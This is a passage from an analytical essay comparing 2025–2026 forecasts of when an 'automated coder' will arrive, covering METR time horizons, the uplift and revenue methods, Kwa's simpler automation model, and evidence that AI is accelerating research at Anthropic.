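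| December 2025 | AC | Kokotajlo | 3 years |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo | 1 year |

Lifland's requirement for AC is 125 years, more than twelve times the 10 years he set for a superhuman coder (SC), although AC is the weaker milestone. The April threshold for SC left out its speed and number of copies, and without those, SC and AC require nearly the same ability. The two figures are therefore estimates of much the same thing. Lifland had been very unsure of the 10-year figure, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

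Lifland explains why he chose such long horizons in an appendix written with Jurkovic. He guessed that an AI would qualify as an automated coder if it could fairly consistently do real jobs that take the best people six months. He then multiplied by 20 to convert this into a horizon on METR's tasks. Real work gives poorer feedback than those tasks, so an AI can do well on them and still struggle at a company. The people METR timed were also competent but not the best, and they were new to the code. On problems from METR's own codebase, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as those who knew it. If a task takes a newcomer ten hours and an insider one hour, an AI that completes it has a ten-hour horizon by METR's measure but has done only an hour of the insider's work.

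Jurkovic drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. METR's human testers had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes, so he thought AI might beat people at many coding tasks once it reached that level. He considered ten years a sensible upper bound.

Thomas Kwa of METR, who set out the model's equations in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, called both 3 years and 125 years "complete overkill". Brendan Halstead, one of the model's builders, replied that about 130 years was "maybe reasonable" and referred him to Lifland's written rationale. Another commenter defended the long horizon as an allowance for tacit knowledge, which staff have but nobody has written down. Kokotajlo agreed with Kwa about 125 years and said this was a big part of why his own figure was lower.

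Kwa's objection was about automating enough coding that experiments and research taste become the bottleneck. That is easier than reaching AC, which also requires automating the last awkward tasks, so even if he is right, a 125-year horizon may not be too long for AC. He also asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with less. This is harder to answer, because METR's definition doesn't specify which and human working times for such projects are hard to collect. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have almost given up measuring horizons by 2027.

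The horizon also varies with the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check at around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite. It puts the horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies at a third to a half of the horizon on the suite. The same AI's horizons on these two kinds of task can therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or between five and six doublings.

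### How far the date depends on the trend

The required horizon has less effect on the forecast if the doublings keep getting shorter. Raising it from 10 years to 125 adds 3.6 doublings. With the April 2025 growth figures, these add 16 months to the forecast if every doubling takes 4.5 months, but less than three months if each takes 10% less time than the one before, because the doublings are very short by then.

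Halstead's test runs in the forum comments fit this. When he made each doubling only 1% easier than the last, the forecast date for AC was January 2040. He couldn't get a date that late by raising the required horizon alone, even to the website's maximum.

Kokotajlo tried steady growth with his own parameters, and the predicted arrival of AC moved from 2029 to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months as well, as in the recent data, it was 2030. He wasn't sure he should have left the required horizon unchanged in these runs. He reads a horizon as the task length beyond which a company would do better to hire a person. On that reading, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This is his main argument for accelerating growth, but it depends on his reading. METR scores an AI by its absolute success rate, and people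 also fail more often at longer tasks, so an AI could be better than people at every length and still have a finite horizon.

In February 2026, Kwa published a research note, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He found that the parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling gets could move AC from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizon was too poorly defined to pin that parameter down, and built a model that does without it. His model has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. The share of AI research and development that AI can do, f, depends directly on effective compute:

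f = 1 / (1 + (H/E)^v)

E is effective compute, H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads as E grows. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so if AI can do a share f of the tasks, the same human labour gets 1/(1 − f) times as much done. Kwa guessed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives a factor of 1.33 to 2. At 99% the factor is 100. Raising f from 50% to 99% takes a thousand times as much effective compute at one end of his range for v, and about 240 million times as much at the other.

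The median date for 99% automation was 2032, but this isn't a forecast of AC. The target is harder than AC because it includes research as well as coding, but easier because it leaves 1% of the work to people, whereas AC leaves them no coding. Kwa designed the model so that automation approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Lifland liked the idea of relying more on uplift, but he thought the model gave an implausibly high probability to 99% automation coming before 2040. He also doubted that uplift data would narrow the range of dates much. After the two talked, both thought it plausible that uplift would be the better basis for forecasts by the end of 2026.

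### Coding uplift and revenue

The group made uplift its preferred method in August. By then it doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponded to an automated coder. Kokotajlo had wanted to use uplift since December but lacked the data.

The simple version of the method, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolates uplift minus 1, which is the part that AI adds. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. If U₀ is today's uplift, d the time in which uplift minus 1 doubles, and U the uplift when AC arrives, then

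time to AC = d × log₂((U − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for today's uplift, 5 months for the doubling time and 20 for the uplift at AC. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives these dates:

| Change | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| Uplift at AC of 32, the full model's figure | September 2028 |
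| Uplift today of 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.04 | spring 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The choice of threshold was a major problem with time horizons, but here it moves the date by only about four months. The weak point is the estimate of present-day uplift. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 produced an estimate of 4. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound and settled on 2, partly because Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher he respects, had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole.

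There is even less evidence for the doubling time. The figure from Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland's and Greenblatt's views on the pace. The group pointed out that a constant bias in the surveys wouldn't affect the trend much. But the 1.25 is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the 4 is a geometric mean, so some of the rise may come from the change of sample and statistic.

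Halstead worried instead that AC might be delayed by what he called "epistemics and alignment", roughly whether the AI judges its own work soundly and does what its users want. If improvements in these lag behind technical skill, uplift will grow more slowly.

The revenue method assumes that the leading AI developer's revenue grows exponentially with AI capability, and the forecasters guess how much revenue it would have when AC arrives. Under the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one author suggested that a possible sign of AC would be AI coding income about to overtake the combined pay of all software engineers. One advantage of revenue is that companies count it carefully. It had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The group expected a slowdown and assumed that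 revenue would grow fivefold to sevenfold a year.

Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post trusted this method least, because much of the year's AI revenue came from trial projects and supplier-financed spending. Another pointed out that competition could hold revenue down however capable the models became.

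All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. I would be wary of counting this as three independent confirmations.

The methods determine only the effective compute at which AC arrives, and they share the model's assumptions about how fast effective compute grows. The group acknowledged that its existing views might have biased its choice of parameters, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his parameters.

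### The forecasts of 2026

Because the milestone stayed the same from December to August, the medians for AC can be compared directly. The August figures include 80% intervals.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |

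In April, both forecasters moved their forecasts for AC about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that METR had revised its time horizon measurements and new models had stayed on the fast trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he required for AC from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this brings his forecast forward by about six months, or less if the doublings are getting shorter. So up to a third of the shift in his forecast came from a new view of what AC requires, even though the definition of AC hadn't become easier to meet. Forecasts of AC can therefore assume different required horizons, which matters when comparing them.

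The August changes were smaller. Kokotajlo moved the full model's date one month earlier because events seemed to be going about 75% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a pace that would bring AC in mid-2027. Halstead thought the model's forecast was overconfident, so he lowered the probability of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

In November the headline milestone changed to SAR, the AI that makes human researchers unnecessary. Lifland and colleagues all expected it to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The post's summary has no date for AC, but AC must come no later than SAR because an SAR also has to be able to do the coding. For Lifland, that puts AC at least two years earlier than his August median.

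The main evidence was a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically (plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%.

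They then estimated SAR's arrival in several ways. Extending self-reported labour uplift gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027. When they kept only the model's simulations that matched the 1.7, the median was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required the simulations to match the much smaller speed-up estimated for May.

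All of this depends heavily on one company and one investigation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but also that Anthropic had redacted part of the report. He accepted the direction of the new forecasts but not their full extent. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

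### How one could tell that AC has arrived

A reader of the April update asked how the group would know that AC had arrived, since companies might never clearly prefer losing their engineers to losing their AI. A company is unlikely to dismiss its coders to find out, but it could run a smaller test in which one team does all its engineering with AI alone for some months while a similar team works without any AI. Researchers in both teams would still decide what to build. AC would have arrived if the AI-only team kept up with the other team on every kind of engineering the company does, within its share of the 5% compute limit. The team without AI would make the test expensive, because its engineers would have to work as they did years ago.

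Companies publish figures that are easier to collect but less informative about AC, because they don't show what would happen without the engineers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026), Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, and AI led 26% of its research and development.

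*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question more directly. By August, agents that staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and staff were building tools to keep track of the agents. Anthropic was still hiring, though a smaller share of its openings were for junior technical staff.

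This suggests that the agents still depend on people, which counts against AC. It doesn't rule AC out, because unsupervised agents might do much worse than supervised ones and still match human coders who have no AI.

Some people argue that Anthropic has passed a different milestone, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has said that it may meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that it already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

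An AI can double the pace of research without being an automated coder. In the earlier example, an AI that did 95% of coding tasks, and left the other 5% to the company's engineers, multiplied a team's coding labour by 89. By the December model's rule for large teams, that makes coding about 9.4 times as fast. By the model's equation for experiments, research then goes almost exactly twice as fast.

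In August, all three forecasters gave AC at most about a 10% chance of arriving before 2027. The November evidence should raise those estimates, but it concerns the pace of research rather than whether companies still need human coders. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) similarly argues that, in forecasting generally, experts extend the trends that are easy to measure instead of tracking how close AI is to doing AI research. It proposes a new way to track this, named after O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves. For AC, the useful version would list every coding task at an AI company and record which ones still need a person.
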